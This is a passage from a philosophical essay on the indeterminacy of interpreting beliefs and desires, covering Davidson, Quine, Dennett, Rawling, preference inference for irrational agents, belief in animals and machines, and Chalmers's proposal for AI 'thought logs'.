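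The same work develops the comparison with length. People normally use numbers that add, so the total length of two planks laid end to end is the sum of their lengths. But one could replace each length *x* with 10 to the power *x* and multiply the planks' numbers instead of adding them. Physicists would have to rewrite any law that involves length, such as the law that a spring's pull is proportional to how far it has stretched, but the rewritten law would describe the same springs. Similarly, Zynda has renumbered the woman's beliefs and rewritten the rule for choosing to match, and her psychology need not have changed.

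This reply doesn't work for every rival. If an interpreter merely renumbers beliefs, two beliefs with the same old number must have the same new one. Zynda's rule passes this test, since it turns both beliefs of degree 0.5 into 5.5. But when the interpreter lets her desires depend on the weather, one belief of degree 0.5 becomes 0.8 and another becomes 0.2. The two accounts differ on whether she thinks rain more likely than dry weather, so they can't just be two ways of writing down the same beliefs. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* therefore treats them as different accounts of her psychology. The pair of accounts that Jeffrey's theory allows also fails this test, because two beliefs of degree 0.5 become 0.75 and 0.25.

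Attitudes to risk raise a further problem, because someone who pays very little for a bet may doubt that she will win, or she may expect to win as often as not but dislike taking chances. An interpreter can make up for many changes in the degrees of belief he attributes to her by also changing the attitude to risk he attributes. The two accounts are most naturally read as attributing different states of mind, since only the second describes her as cautious.

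These accounts differ only if degrees of belief are more than a device for summarising preferences. They are more than that if beliefs should also fit the evidence and are expressed in speech, as both Davidson and Lewis thought. A woman who thinks rain four times as likely as dry weather, for example, ought to have some reason for thinking so and ought to be surprised if the day stays dry.

### When people choose badly

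All these methods assume that people make sensible choices given what they believe and want. But people put things off, forget and misjudge risks. An observer who allows for this has to find out both what someone wants and how her choices fall short of it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate what a person wants from how she acts on it. They were interested in machines that learn what people want by watching them, but their proof applies to any observer. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume he already knows what the person would do in every situation. He has to explain this behaviour with a reward function, which specifies how much she values each action in each situation, and a "planner", which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes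 all her biases and mistakes.

The first part of the proof shows that for any behaviour, there is a planner that produces exactly that behaviour whatever the person's reward function. The observed behaviour is therefore compatible with every possible desire. More observation doesn't help, because the observer already knows everything the person would do. This problem differs from two familiar ones. Doubling all the rewards is harmless because it doesn't change what anyone prefers, and an observer can often learn more about a perfectly rational person by watching her in new surroundings.

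A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they found that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. Suppose that the woman takes her umbrella whenever the forecast is bad and leaves it at home otherwise. The absurd explanations include these:

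- She wants nothing, and she would behave in this way whatever she wanted.
- She wants to do precisely what she does at each moment, and she always does what she most wants.
- She wants to avoid precisely what she does at each moment, and she always does what she least wants.

Each of these is just a description of her behaviour with a few lines of program added. Any other explanation also has to generate all of her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter. Sensible explanations have absurd counterparts too. If she wants to stay dry and usually picks good ways to do so, an observer can instead say that she wants to get soaked and usually picks the worst ways to do it. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the original, since it adds only two minus signs.

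The proof applies to programming languages in which steps such as reversing a sign are short. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was a single symbol, but that would build a preference for it into the language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, mainly because a sensible explanation has to specify a person's biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that treats this as a mistake has to specify how large the mistake is in each case, while the absurd explanations do not need the idea of a mistake.

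The result supports Davidson's view that nobody can attribute attitudes without presuming that the subject is largely rational. He would reject the interpretation on which the woman always does what she least wants, because a creature that never acted on its desires would not have any. He would also have a reason to reject the one on which she wants only to do what she is doing at each moment. Those desires are consistent, but an interpreter also looks for desires he can understand. The theorem doesn't show that different sensible explanations can be equally good, so it is better evidence for the need for charity than for indeterminacy. It also leaves out facts about the brain, which might show that no process in the woman's brain works out the best way of staying dry and then makes her do the opposite.

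Armstrong and Mindermann call the further principles an observer needs "normative assumptions", and researchers have tried several. A common one is that people are noisily rational: they make random mistakes, but the better an option is for them, the more likely they are to choose it. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch proved in 2021 that an assumption of this type can fix a person's rewards except for an added constant. An observer who knows how noisy her choices are can work out the rewards to that extent if he sees her choose either in sufficiently different surroundings or with two different known degrees of patience.

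But many human mistakes aren't random. If a man means to save money but spends it every Friday, an observer who assumes only random mistakes will conclude that he doesn't want to save. Some researchers have therefore built particular biases into their models, such as overweighting the near future, and estimated the biases and preferences together. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a more flexible attempt, in which a program starts with a model of people as noisily rational and then adjusts the model of their planning to fit their systematic mistakes. They think this approach is promising and hope that a few modest assumptions will let an observer learn the rest from data.

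People often agree about who is being irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. But a 1984 study found that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and people within a single culture disagree about which choices between gambles are rational. If two observers know everything a man would do and still disagree about whether his Friday spending is a lapse or what he really wants, his choices can't show which of them is right.

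## Whether rival interpretations describe the same facts

Davidson thought that interpretations that fit all the evidence equally well do not really disagree. Suppose two observers know everything a man would ever do, yet describe his desires differently. Most people would conclude that at least one of them is wrong, but Davidson compared such interpretations to temperature scales. A Celsius thermometer that shows 0 and a Fahrenheit thermometer that shows 32 indicate the same temperature.

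If the comparison is sound, indeterminacy does not threaten the reality of belief. But the comparison also raises a doubt about the indeterminacy thesis, because the two thermometers do not assign the air different temperatures, while the thesis holds that at least two correct interpretations assign a subject different attitudes.

### What a scale preserves

Davidson knew the theory of measurement well. He began working on it with Suppes and J. J. C. McKinsey after moving to Stanford in 1951, as Lepore and Ludwig recount. In "What Is Present to the Mind?" (1989), Davidson used weight as his first example. The Koh-i-Noor diamond weighs about as much as 490 grains of wheat. We could say everything we want about weight by comparing objects in this way, but it is quicker to give each object a number. Saying that the diamond weighs 109 carats doesn't imply that the number 109 is inside it. On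 another scale it would have a different number, but if it weighs twice as much as some other stone, its number will be twice as large on every scale.

Temperature scales preserve less than this. To convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, we multiply by 1.8 and add 32.

| | Celsius | Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|
| Water from a cold tap | 10 | 50 |
| A warm room | 20 | 68 |
| A hot afternoon | 30 | 86 |

Both scales put the water, the room and the afternoon in the same order. On both, the difference between the water and the room equals the difference between the room and the afternoon. But the room's number is twice the water's only in Celsius, so "twice as warm" describes the numbers and not the room. Ludwig explains that we can assign 0 to any temperature and 100 to any higher one, and those two choices fix the rest of the scale. The features that matter are those that stay the same whichever scale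 we choose. As Davidson (1998) writes in *Replies to My Critics*, "Only invariances are 'facts of the matter'".

When we interpret people, we use our own sentences as we use numbers in measurement. Sentences suit this purpose because, like beliefs, they stand in logical relations and are true or false depending on how the world is. "Everything is white" implies "Snow is white", and the first belief likewise implies the second. An interpreter uses a sentence to locate a belief among other beliefs and in relation to the world, but the believer need not have that sentence in mind. Davidson thought that Searle and Fodor missed this when they supposed that two quite different sentences reporting what someone thinks must report two thoughts. He compared this to supposing that a yardstick changes when we call it 36 inches long.

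The comparison with measurement scales works well for the speaker who talks about Rome. A rule converts the ordinary interpretation into the shifted one, and every sentence keeps its truth conditions and logical relations. The comparison works badly for the teal scarf, because Davidson's belief about the scarf is false on one account and true on the other. A temperature's sign can also differ between scales. Air at −5 degrees Celsius is at 23 degrees Fahrenheit, so we conclude that being positive is not a property of the air. By the same reasoning, we should conclude that there is no fact about whether Davidson was right about the scarf. This is uncomfortable because a belief's relation to the world was one of the two features we were supposed to use sentences to track.

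Davidson responded as he had to Hacking, by treating the two accounts as being about different languages. When we revise our report of what someone meant, he wrote in 1998, we silently change the language we take that person to be speaking. But the interpreters of the speaker's remark about the scarf also report, in their own language, what he believes. One says he believes the scarf is green, and the other says he believes it is green or bluish. Both interpreters know that these are different claims about the scarf and that only one is true.

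### Rawling's objection

Rawling, who wrote his doctoral dissertation under Davidson, asks what stays the same when we move from one correct interpretation to another. When we switch from feet to metres, the objects we measure stay the same, and a longer object still gets a larger number. We can also convert between scales by a rule, such as multiplying yards by three to get feet. Rawling says that no such rule converts one interpretation into another. He doesn't think this alone ruins the comparison between interpretation and measurement, but he insists that something must stay the same.

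Rival interpretations attribute different beliefs and desires to the subject, so these do not seem to be the facts that both describe. The belief that *p* on one interpretation is the belief that *q* on another, and a single interpreter can state both in her own language. Since we identify beliefs partly by their content, a belief with a different content seems to be a different belief.

Rawling argues that rival interpretations needn't agree even about how many attitudes a person has, so they may not be giving the same beliefs different labels, as two scales do with the same temperature. In his example, one interpreter takes a movement to be a signal and another takes it to be a scratch. Suppose that a woman at an auction lifts her hand to her ear. If she is bidding, she wants the vase, thinks the auctioneer is watching and expects him to understand. If she is scratching, fewer attitudes,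 if any, explain the movement. The second interpretation includes nothing that matches her belief that the auctioneer is watching, so the two interpretations can't be giving that belief two labels.

According to Rawling, only a person's behavioural dispositions stay the same across interpretations. These are facts about how her body would move in various circumstances, stated without psychological terms. Every adequate interpretation has to fit them and respect the principle of charity, but interpretations can otherwise differ.

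This makes Davidson look like an instrumentalist about the mind. Instrumentalists about science treat a theory of unobservable particles as a tool for predicting observations. If two such theories predict equally well, an instrumentalist will use either, because he does not assume that the particles exist. Rawling argues that Davidson has to treat beliefs in the same way. Beliefs must go beyond the evidence if many interpretations fit it, but they cannot if fitting the evidence is all that makes an interpretation correct. Nothing can meet both conditions, so on this argument there are no beliefs.

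Davidson could hardly accept the view that there are no beliefs or other attitudes. An interpreter who follows the principle of charity takes most of the subject's beliefs to be true, so the subject must have beliefs. Rawling adds that without attitudes there would be no statements or knowledge either, so nobody could state the view or know that it was correct.

But the argument needs the premise that the interpretations conflict, which Davidson denied. Even if they conflict in places, they may agree in others. If every acceptable interpretation of the woman has her believing that she is in an auction room, the argument gives no reason to doubt that she believes it. Rawling also stipulates that both readings of the movement fit all the evidence, without showing how they could. When the lot is sold to her, a woman who was bidding will normally get out her purse, and one who was scratching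 will protest. An interpreter might explain away either reaction, but he would then have to explain away everything that followed from it.

Ludwig accepts only part of the objection. He thinks Davidson can allow the reported content to vary, as long as interpreters use the different sentences to track the same belief. He is more troubled by the possibility that interpretations might differ on which of a person's states are attitudes, and he doesn't see how Davidson could rule it out. But he suggests a way to save the principle of charity. An interpreter can apply it to each interpretation separately, requiring most of the beliefs that interpretation assigns to be true, without assuming that other acceptable interpretations assign the same ones.

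### Davidson's reply and Rogonyan's defence

Davidson replied in 2001, in the volume that contained an earlier version of Rawling's objection. Garris Rogonyan quotes parts of what seems to be the reply. According to Rogonyan (2016), in *Measuring the Mental*, Davidson appealed to rules that replace every object with another, like the rule that shifts Rome 100 miles south. These rules don't change the truth conditions of any sentence. Davidson concluded that we can't tell which of the resulting "languages" the speaker uses, because there is no difference in what we attribute to her.

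This shows that Rawling was wrong to say that no rule ever converts one interpretation into another. But it doesn't help with the woman at the auction, since no exchange of objects turns a bid into a scratch. A conversion rule also isn't enough to show that two interpretations agree. Bolker's formulas convert one set of beliefs and desires into another, but the two sets can differ over whether someone thinks rain is as likely as dry weather. For Davidson's purposes, the rule must also leave the beliefs unchanged.

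Rogonyan defends the analogy against several critics, who he thinks confuse indeterminacy with underdetermination because they assume that only one theory can be true. One of them, the philosopher Tim Crane, pointed out in 1990 that "2.2 pounds" and "1 kilogram" pick out the same weight. By contrast, Crane argued, a different proposition makes for a different belief, just as being the son of a different father would be a different state. Rogonyan replies that we can also describe a son as a brother, a nephew or an heir, and that in the right circumstances these are equivalent descriptions of his place in the family. This reply is not convincing, because a boy who becomes a brother when his sister is born was already a son, so the two words state different facts about him.

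Rogonyan has a better answer to an objection from Lepore and Ludwig. We can represent temperatures by different sets of numbers because numbers have more structure than temperatures. One number can be twice another, for example, even when this ratio means nothing for the temperatures. In his later comments, Ludwig argues that an interpreter's language would likewise have to be richer than the speaker's. But two English speakers can interpret each other, and neither's language is richer than the other's. Rogonyan answers that a temperature corresponds to a belief, not to a whole language. English can have many sentences for reporting one belief even if the believer also speaks English.

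That answer explains how there can be surplus sentences without a poorer language. It doesn't show that the difference between "The scarf is green" and "The scarf is green or bluish" is mere surplus, and Rogonyan grants that the colour example is much less trivial than the one about Rome. He proposes treating the two accounts as assigning Davidson two languages, as if Davidson reported the temperature sometimes on one scale and sometimes on the other. But when someone reports an actual temperature, we can find out which scale they are using.

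### Whether there is something we cannot know

The American philosopher Richard Rorty admired Davidson but wanted him to give up indeterminacy. Quine had said that two incompatible translations can fit the same arrangement of elementary particles, and had concluded that there is no fact about which is correct. Rorty (1997) replied in *Davidson between Wittgenstein and Tarski* that descriptions of atoms are no more in touch with reality than descriptions of beliefs or politics. He thought of them all as tools, like a screwdriver and a wrench. He saw no use for a distinction between subjects that have facts and subjects that don't, and couldn't see how indeterminacy differed from ordinary underdetermination.

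Davidson replied that beliefs and desires are "every bit as real as atoms and baseball bats". Indeterminacy arises whenever a vocabulary is rich enough to describe one thing in two ways. For example, we can report where two people are standing by saying that one is on the left or that the other is on the right. No amount of evidence could settle which description to use, just as none could settle whether to measure fields in acres or hectares. Underdetermination is different, because later evidence may show that a theory that fits everything observed so far is wrong.

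Davidson's indeterminacy is not just a limit on what interpreters can know. Two encyclopedias disagree on this point, but these remarks settle it. Someone can be ignorant only if there is something he doesn't know, and Davidson wrote in "Indeterminism and Antirealism" that when a speaker can't tell which way of representing his thoughts is right, "there is nothing more for him to know". He also denied that this makes the speaker's thoughts vague or unreal. On his view, people really have attitudes, and we are free only to choose between equally good methods of interpreting them. Once we have chosen a method, attributions of attitudes are objectively true or false.

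Davidson's official position is that rival interpretations describe the same facts, but he qualified it in his reply to Rorty. Interpreters want a person to be consistent, to act in her own interests and to believe what her evidence supports. Davidson wrote that these norms can favour conflicting interpretations, and that there may be no clear grounds for preferring one. He acknowledged that physical measurement lacks this kind of indeterminacy, but he still called it harmless, as just another case of describing what is invariant in more than one way.

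It is doubtful that Davidson was entitled to compare rival interpretations to measurements in acres and hectares. When a gardener waters his tomatoes in the rain, one interpretation may make him more consistent and another may make him better informed about soil. The two differ over whether he believes that rain reaches the roots. If further evidence never favoured either, and if the only facts were those on which such interpretations agree, there would be no fact about whether he believes it. Davidson could accept that result, but the choice between acres and hectares never has such a consequence.

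Davidson also retracted his claim in "Mental Events" that indeterminacy is part of the reason psychology cannot be reduced to physics. By 1998 he considered the claim an obvious error, since the harmless kind of indeterminacy occurs in every science. He now held that psychology is irreducible because its concepts depend on norms of rationality. So a philosopher can accept that psychology is irreducible without accepting that beliefs are indeterminate.

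Davidson said in 1997 that the analogy with measurement is "imperfect in an essential respect". Two people can agree about the properties of numbers before they measure anything, but they can't agree about what their sentences mean before they interpret anyone, because reaching that agreement would already require interpretation. Rorty, following the philosopher Bjørn Ramberg, took this to mean that nobody can step outside the exchange with other people to check it against an independent standard. Davidson thought that mutual interpretation was the only standard of objectivity we have, and he did not conclude that judgements about other minds are merely subjective.

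This imperfection gives Rawling's objection some support. We can state the facts about the diamond's weight without using any scale, by comparing the diamond with grains of wheat, but we have no similar way to state what someone believes without using somebody's sentences. Without any interpretation, we can still describe what she says and does in various circumstances, but we are then describing the dispositions that Rawling said would remain.

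### Quine and Dennett

Quine drew a harsher conclusion than Davidson. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he doubted whether there was anything to find, not whether we could find it. He accepted facts about temperature because the average energy of moving molecules fixes them, but he thought nothing physical fixes a translation in this way. He also thought talk of beliefs, an "essentially dramatic idiom", had no place in serious science. Davidson read him generously, as rejecting the abstract meanings that philosophers had invented but not ordinary reports of what people think. Since Quine allowed that we can't do without such reports, Davidson thought they could hardly be empty.

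Daniel Dennett agreed with Davidson that beliefs are real and with Quine that good interpretations can conflict. *Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) starts with a picture made of 900 black and white dots. We could describe it by listing the colour of every dot, but if it shows black and white bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions is shorter. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description shorter than the full list. Beliefs and desires pass this test easily. Anyone can use them to predict that a man will duck if we throw a brick at him, but nobody could work this out by tracing the light from the brick to his eyes and the signals from his eyes to his muscles.

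Two people can find different patterns in the same data. Jones may prefer a simple pattern with many exceptions, and Brown a complicated one with fewer. If they bet on what comes next, both can get rich. Dennett makes the same point about two interpretations of a woman called Ella, which agree on the general shape of her beliefs and desires but not on every point. The made-up numbers below show how the two interpretations' predictions might turn out.

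| | Occasions |
|---|---|
| Brown and Jones are both right | 80 |
| Both are wrong | 6 |
| Only Brown is right | 7 |
| Only Jones is right | 7 |

Brown and Jones each predict Ella's behaviour correctly 87 times out of 100 and treat the other 13 as noise. If their failures contain no pattern that either could use to improve his account, Dennett sees nothing that would make one of them the true account of what Ella believes. This holds even if the failures include something serious. Brown may correctly predict that Ella will kill herself, when Jones does not, and still be wrong about whether she will order the steak or the lobster. A closer look at her last moments would favour Brown, but Dennett says that neither man was trying to predict her at that level of detail.

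Dennett thought Davidson's comparison with thermometers was flawed because rival interpretations can lead to different bets, while using Fahrenheit instead of Celsius never does. He thought Davidson could switch analogies without serious difficulty, provided that Davidson gave up the view that indeterminacy is trivial.

Davidson replied in 1997 that a set of beliefs and desires predicts nothing without a theory of how people act on them, so two interpreters may predict different things just because they hold different theories. The different bets therefore don't show that Brown and Jones attribute incompatible attitudes. This is a fair criticism of the example, but it doesn't apply to another of Dennett's examples, in which two people can agree exactly about what a machine will do and still disagree about which of its outputs are errors, because they disagree about which program it is running.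 Dennett thought the question of which program it is really running has no answer. If the same can happen with people, two interpreters could agree about everything a man will do on Fridays but disagree about whether his spending is a lapse.

Dennett did not show that any actual person is like this. He allowed that one of two rival interpretations will often prove better in the end, and claimed only that this need not always happen.

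Philosophers have found Dennett's position hard to classify. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote his 1987 sketch of what he saw as an emerging consensus that there are, strictly speaking, no beliefs, though we can't do without talking about them. But Stich, in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*, reports that Dennett came to regret calling his view "instrumentalism" and said he had always been a sort of realist. By 1991 he preferred to describe the view and let others choose the label.

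| | Quine | Davidson | Dennett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can equally good interpretations conflict? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What are the facts? | The physical facts, including dispositions to speak | Whatever all good interpretations preserve | The patterns that each interpretation describes |
| What is the status of beliefs? | Useful in daily life but not in serious science | As real as atoms | As real as other patterns that help us predict |

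Davidson's account fits the example about Rome best, but Dennett's fits the scarf and the gardener better, because the rival interpretations in those two cases really do disagree. The thesis needs cases like these, since it requires interpretations that assign different attitudes.

### Whether indeterminate beliefs can cause actions

Davidson's theory of action requires beliefs and desires to cause people's actions. Rawling points out that instrumentalism would ruin this theory, because there would be no beliefs or desires to cause anything. Davidson made a similar complaint about Dennett's patterns. He held that a pattern is an abstraction, like a centre of gravity, and that abstractions have no effects. Forces act on an object, not on its centre of gravity. Beliefs, by contrast, are states of a physical body, and things in the world can change them.

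In simple cases, a mental event can cause an action even if its content is indeterminate. Boiling water scalds a hand whether we give its temperature as 100 degrees Celsius or 212 degrees Fahrenheit. Similarly, if mental events are physical events, a single event in Davidson's brain may count as judging the scarf green on one account and as judging it green or bluish on the other. On both accounts, that event caused him to say "green".

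Lasting beliefs are less straightforward. In "Mental Events", Davidson noted that his theory does not cover states if they are different from events. Noticing the rain is an event, but believing that umbrellas keep people dry is a state that can last for decades. Davidson also held that a person has a belief if a certain description is true of her, and that this requires no extra thing inside her. He would presumably have to say that events such as noticing the rain are the causes, and that they have the effects they do because of the state she is in.

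The difficulty is more serious when interpretations disagree about someone's reasons. If the woman wants both to stay dry and to return the umbrella to her colleague, Davidson's theory implies that she acts on whichever desire causes her to pick it up. But suppose one interpretation identifies the event that moved her arm with the desire to stay dry, and an equally good one identifies it with the desire to return the umbrella. The same event moved her arm on both interpretations, so we can't tell her reason from the cause. If Rawling is right about the woman at the auction, it may not even be settled whether she did anything on purpose.

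Dennett can accept rival interpretations more easily than Davidson because he has a broader idea of causation. He imagines a restaurant that puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign will draw a larger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what it means to passers-by predicts the size of the crowd better than the colour of its letters. Dennett thinks anyone who finds a pattern like this has found a causal power. If so, Brown and Jones can each give a real cause of Ella's ordering the lobster, even if one cites a desire that the other doesn't attribute to her. Davidson could not accept this, because he relied on causation to pick out the one reason she acted on.

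## Attributing beliefs to animals and machines

Dennett and Davidson disagreed about how to interpret a woman like Ella, but neither doubted that she has beliefs. Philosophers also disagree about whether a dog or a computer has beliefs at all. Indeterminacy about which beliefs something has doesn't settle whether it has any.

Suppose that two interpretations of the woman with the umbrella are acceptable. On one, she picks it up because she wants to stay dry, and on the other, because she wants to return it to her colleague. Both interpretations explain her action by a desire, so it is settled that she wants something, even if it isn't settled what. Whether she has any desires would be unsettled only if a third, equally acceptable account explained her movements without attributing any.

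The fact that we can interpret a thing's behavior in many ways is not evidence that it has a mind. We could say that a stone wants to lie where it is, or that it wants to fly and believes it can't. Both interpretations fit everything the stone does, and neither gives us a reason to think it wants anything.

### Davidson on language and belief

In "Thought and Talk" (1975), Davidson argued that only a creature that can interpret another's speech has thoughts. In "Rational Animals" (1982), he declined to say whether dolphins or human embryos are rational, because he wanted to know what makes an animal, or anything else, rational. Couto ("Can There be Thought Without Words?", 2022) finds three arguments in these papers and related ones.

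The first is about fine distinctions. Couto imagines a dog, Fido, who wags his tail when his owner, the President of the United States, comes home. A person who lived next door to the President could tell us if she believed that her neighbour was home but not that the President was. Nothing Fido does favours saying he believes that his owner is home over saying he believes that the President is home. Davidson concluded that when a creature can't speak, we lack the evidence for distinctions we normally make when we report thoughts.

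According to the second argument, beliefs come in large groups. Someone who has a belief about a tree must also believe many other things about trees, such as that they grow and need water. No specific set of these beliefs is required, but without a good number of them, the first one wouldn't be about a tree. Davidson couldn't see how a creature without language could show that it had them.

The third argument has two premises:

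1. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, because a believer must grasp that what it believes could be false.
2. A creature has the concept of belief only if it has language.

Davidson supported the second premise with his view that the idea of being wrong arises only between creatures that respond to the same things and to each other's responses. For example, a learner who calls a fox a dog finds that her teacher doesn't agree.

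The first argument is weak for anyone who accepts Davidson's own view of people. It shows at most that nothing settles which belief Fido has, and Davidson thought the same could be true of a speaker. Couto recognizes this problem. In one of Davidson's examples, a person pulls on both ends of a string. She may want to break it or to see which of her arms is stronger. If such uncertainty were a reason to doubt that Fido has beliefs, it would also be a reason to doubt that this person has any. Couto replies that Davidson regarded "mental" and "physical" as two ways of describing events, so he wasn't asking what is literally inside an animal's head, but she concedes that this may not answer the objection.

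Davidson didn't claim much for the first two arguments. He said that the considerations about fine distinctions didn't amount to an argument, and that the holism of belief suggested only that there probably can't be much thought without language. His case therefore depends on the third argument, which he admitted he couldn't complete. He didn't know how to prove that the idea of objective truth comes only from communication, though he had no idea where else it could come from.

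### Dogs and monkeys

Many people will think animals refute the conclusion. The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat and stands barking up at a tree. The obvious explanation is that the dog thinks the cat is up there. If the dog gave up and searched behind the shed, we would naturally say it had changed its mind.

Davidson would answer that a creature can change its behaviour without recognising a mistake. He compared toilet training a child or a dog to fixing a bathtub so that it won't overflow, since neither the bathtub nor the trainee learns a concept. Couto applies this to vervet monkeys. Young vervets often give the wrong alarm call, and they seem to improve when adults correct them. But an observer can't tell from their behaviour whether they realise they were wrong or have only adjusted their calls.

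The distinction is real, and Davidson may be right that a vervet never thinks "I was mistaken". But a creature could lack that thought and still believe that an eagle is overhead. To rule this out, Davidson needs the premise that every believer has the concept of belief, and the examples of training don't support that premise.

Couto argues that Davidson never meant to rule out animal thought, only to say that we can never confirm it. She can cite a passage in which he said he wasn't arguing that monkeys lack beliefs, though he also wrote that neither a week-old infant nor a snail is a rational creature. Her reading fits awkwardly with the exhaustion claim, that a fully informed interpreter could learn all there is to know about what a creature believes. If nothing an interpreter could learn would settle whether a dog has beliefs, the natural conclusion for Davidson is that there is no fact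 about it, rather than a fact that we can't discover.

Couto also insists that a useful explanation need not be literally true. Saying that a heat-seeking missile wants to hit the aircraft and thinks the aircraft has turned left helps us predict where the missile will go. On her view, we have the same practical excuse for talking about Fido's beliefs. Dennett thought that having beliefs is nothing more than being predictable enough in this way.

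### Dennett's intentional systems

Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains with examples. We predict what a pot on a stove will do by using the laws of physics (the physical stance). We predict what an alarm clock will do by assuming that it will do what its maker designed it to do (the design stance). We predict what a person or an advanced chess computer will do by asking what a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires would do (the intentional stance). An intentional system is anything whose behaviour we can usefully predict by taking the intentional stance. We could take that stance towards the alarm clock, but we would learn nothing that we couldn't learn from its design.

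By 1979 Dennett held that a believer is just a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts, and that a system has a particular belief if the most predictive interpretation of it includes that belief. On this definition, whether a system has beliefs and which beliefs it has are separate questions. If two interpretations of a chess computer predict its moves equally well, and better than any others, the computer is a believer, but nothing settles which of the two sets of beliefs it has.

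Malcolm's dog passes Dennett's test without any language. So does a chess program that people describe as thinking it should get its queen out early. Some philosophers take this as an objection. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that if being interpretable in psychological terms is enough for having mental states, we will attribute them to too many artificial systems. Dennett can reply that he counts only systems whose behaviour the intentional stance really helps us predict. But how much it helps depends on what other ways of predicting the system the observer has. An engineer who could trace a simple program by hand would not need to attribute beliefs to it, while her neighbour might find it indispensable to do so. Dennett would have to say that the pattern in the program's behaviour is there for both of them, even if only the neighbour needs it to make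 predictions.

### The body controlled from Mars

A harder test for Dennett is a system that behaves exactly like a person but works very differently inside. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne takes an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke in which a computer on Mars remotely controls a human body that has no brain. The computer contains a vast but finite list of instructions specifying what a typical human would do given any past history and present stimulation. Peacocke thought that the body had no beliefs or desires and was only a Martian puppet.

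Byrne finds this verdict debatable, but he uses the case to ask what an ideal interpreter would have to know. If some inner fact rules out beliefs, we can tell the interpreter that fact, unless it is psychological, because she is supposed to work out the psychology herself. This restriction causes trouble if the body lacks beliefs because thinking Martians control it. She would first have to find out whether the Martians think, and they might be puppets of Venusians, who might be puppets of Plutonians.

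Byrne answers that neither the Martians nor the computer's distance from the body matters. If someone shrank the computer and put it inside the skull, our considered opinion of the body's mental life should stay the same. The list could still count against the body, because the body only looks up its answer to an odd question, while a person has to work one out.

If the list does rule out beliefs, inner facts can defeat an attribution that fits all possible behaviour. Davidson's interpreter, who never looks inside anyone's head, would then be wrong to attribute beliefs to the body, and Davidson's exhaustion claim would be false. But this kind of inner fact would rule out all of the body's beliefs at once. It wouldn't help us choose between two interpretations of a woman with an ordinary brain. One can therefore hold that inner facts settle whether something is a believer and still accept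 Davidson's thesis about what believers believe.

Byrne considers a similar division. He rejects the view that an ideal interpreter would discover everything a person believes, then asks whether we could at least rely on her judgment that someone has a mind. He thinks a convincing counterexample to this weaker view would be very hard to find. But he suspects that the view appeals to us only because we already feel certain that other people have minds, and this certainty doesn't help with the body from Mars.

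### Davidson on thinking machines

Davidson could reject the body on other grounds. In two 1990 essays about machines, reprinted in *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson 2004), he saw no reason in principle why an artefact couldn't think, whatever it was made of, but he thought it would have to meet several conditions.

Davidson held that one condition for having a belief is having a great many other beliefs. A computer of the time could tell a traveller that Alitalia Flight 19 left Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30. Davidson denied that the computer knew this, because it didn't know what a flight was, where Turin was or that Tuesday was a day of the week. He added that someone could in principle supply all the missing information.

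Another condition concerns the speaker's past. Davidson imagined a man who has never met a dog but has met "cogs", animals that look exactly like dogs. The man calls them "dogs", and he would say "That's a dog" if he saw a real one. Davidson thought he would be mistaken, since his word applies to cogs. A computer programmed to say "That's a dog" without ever having encountered one couldn't mean dog by the word, and there would be no reason to think it meant anything. The body from Mars fails this condition for the same reason if its builders wrote the list and it learned nothing for itself.

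These conditions explain why Davidson rejected Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine does well if an interrogator who reads typed answers can't tell it from a person. The answers may be meaningful only because a programmer connected the words with the world. To find out whether the machine means anything, the interrogator has to watch how it responds to things they can both observe. Reading its program wouldn't be enough, just as a complete physical description of a person's brain wouldn't reveal that person's thoughts.

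Current language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to continue a passage and then trained further, easily meet the condition that the computer with the flight times failed. They can explain what a flight is and find Turin on a map. It is harder to assess whether they have the right kind of history. A model trained only on text has processed the word "dog" millions of times, in sentences by people who had encountered dogs, but has had no contact with dogs itself. Davidson wrote that nobody understands a language without many connections between words and experience, which counts against such a model. He also admitted that he couldn't say exactly what kind of history thinking requires, so it is unclear what he should say about a model that also learns from photographs or controls a robot.

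### Chalmers's thought logs

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2025 draft by the philosopher David Chalmers, applies Lewis's problem of Karl to machines. Chalmers wants a "thought log", a running record of an AI system's propositional attitudes. In his example, a chess program's log might list the goal of winning, the judgement, with probability 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move.

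Researchers can already find many of the concepts that are active in a language model. In a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, they sorted its inner activity into 34 million features, of which about 100 are active at a time. One responded to text and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. Chalmers explains why a list of active concepts isn't enough to tell us what a system believes or desires. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even a complete sentence leaves open whether the system believes it or wants it to be true. A program that believes banks often refuse loans to a certain group is very different from one whose goal is that they do.

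Chalmers follows Lewis rather than Davidson. Davidson's interpreter relies on behaviour, and so would have to ignore the internal computations that interpretability researchers study. Lewis imagines interpreting a man called Karl from the physical facts about him. Nobody could know enough of those facts to do this, but researchers can know nearly all the facts about an AI system's computations.

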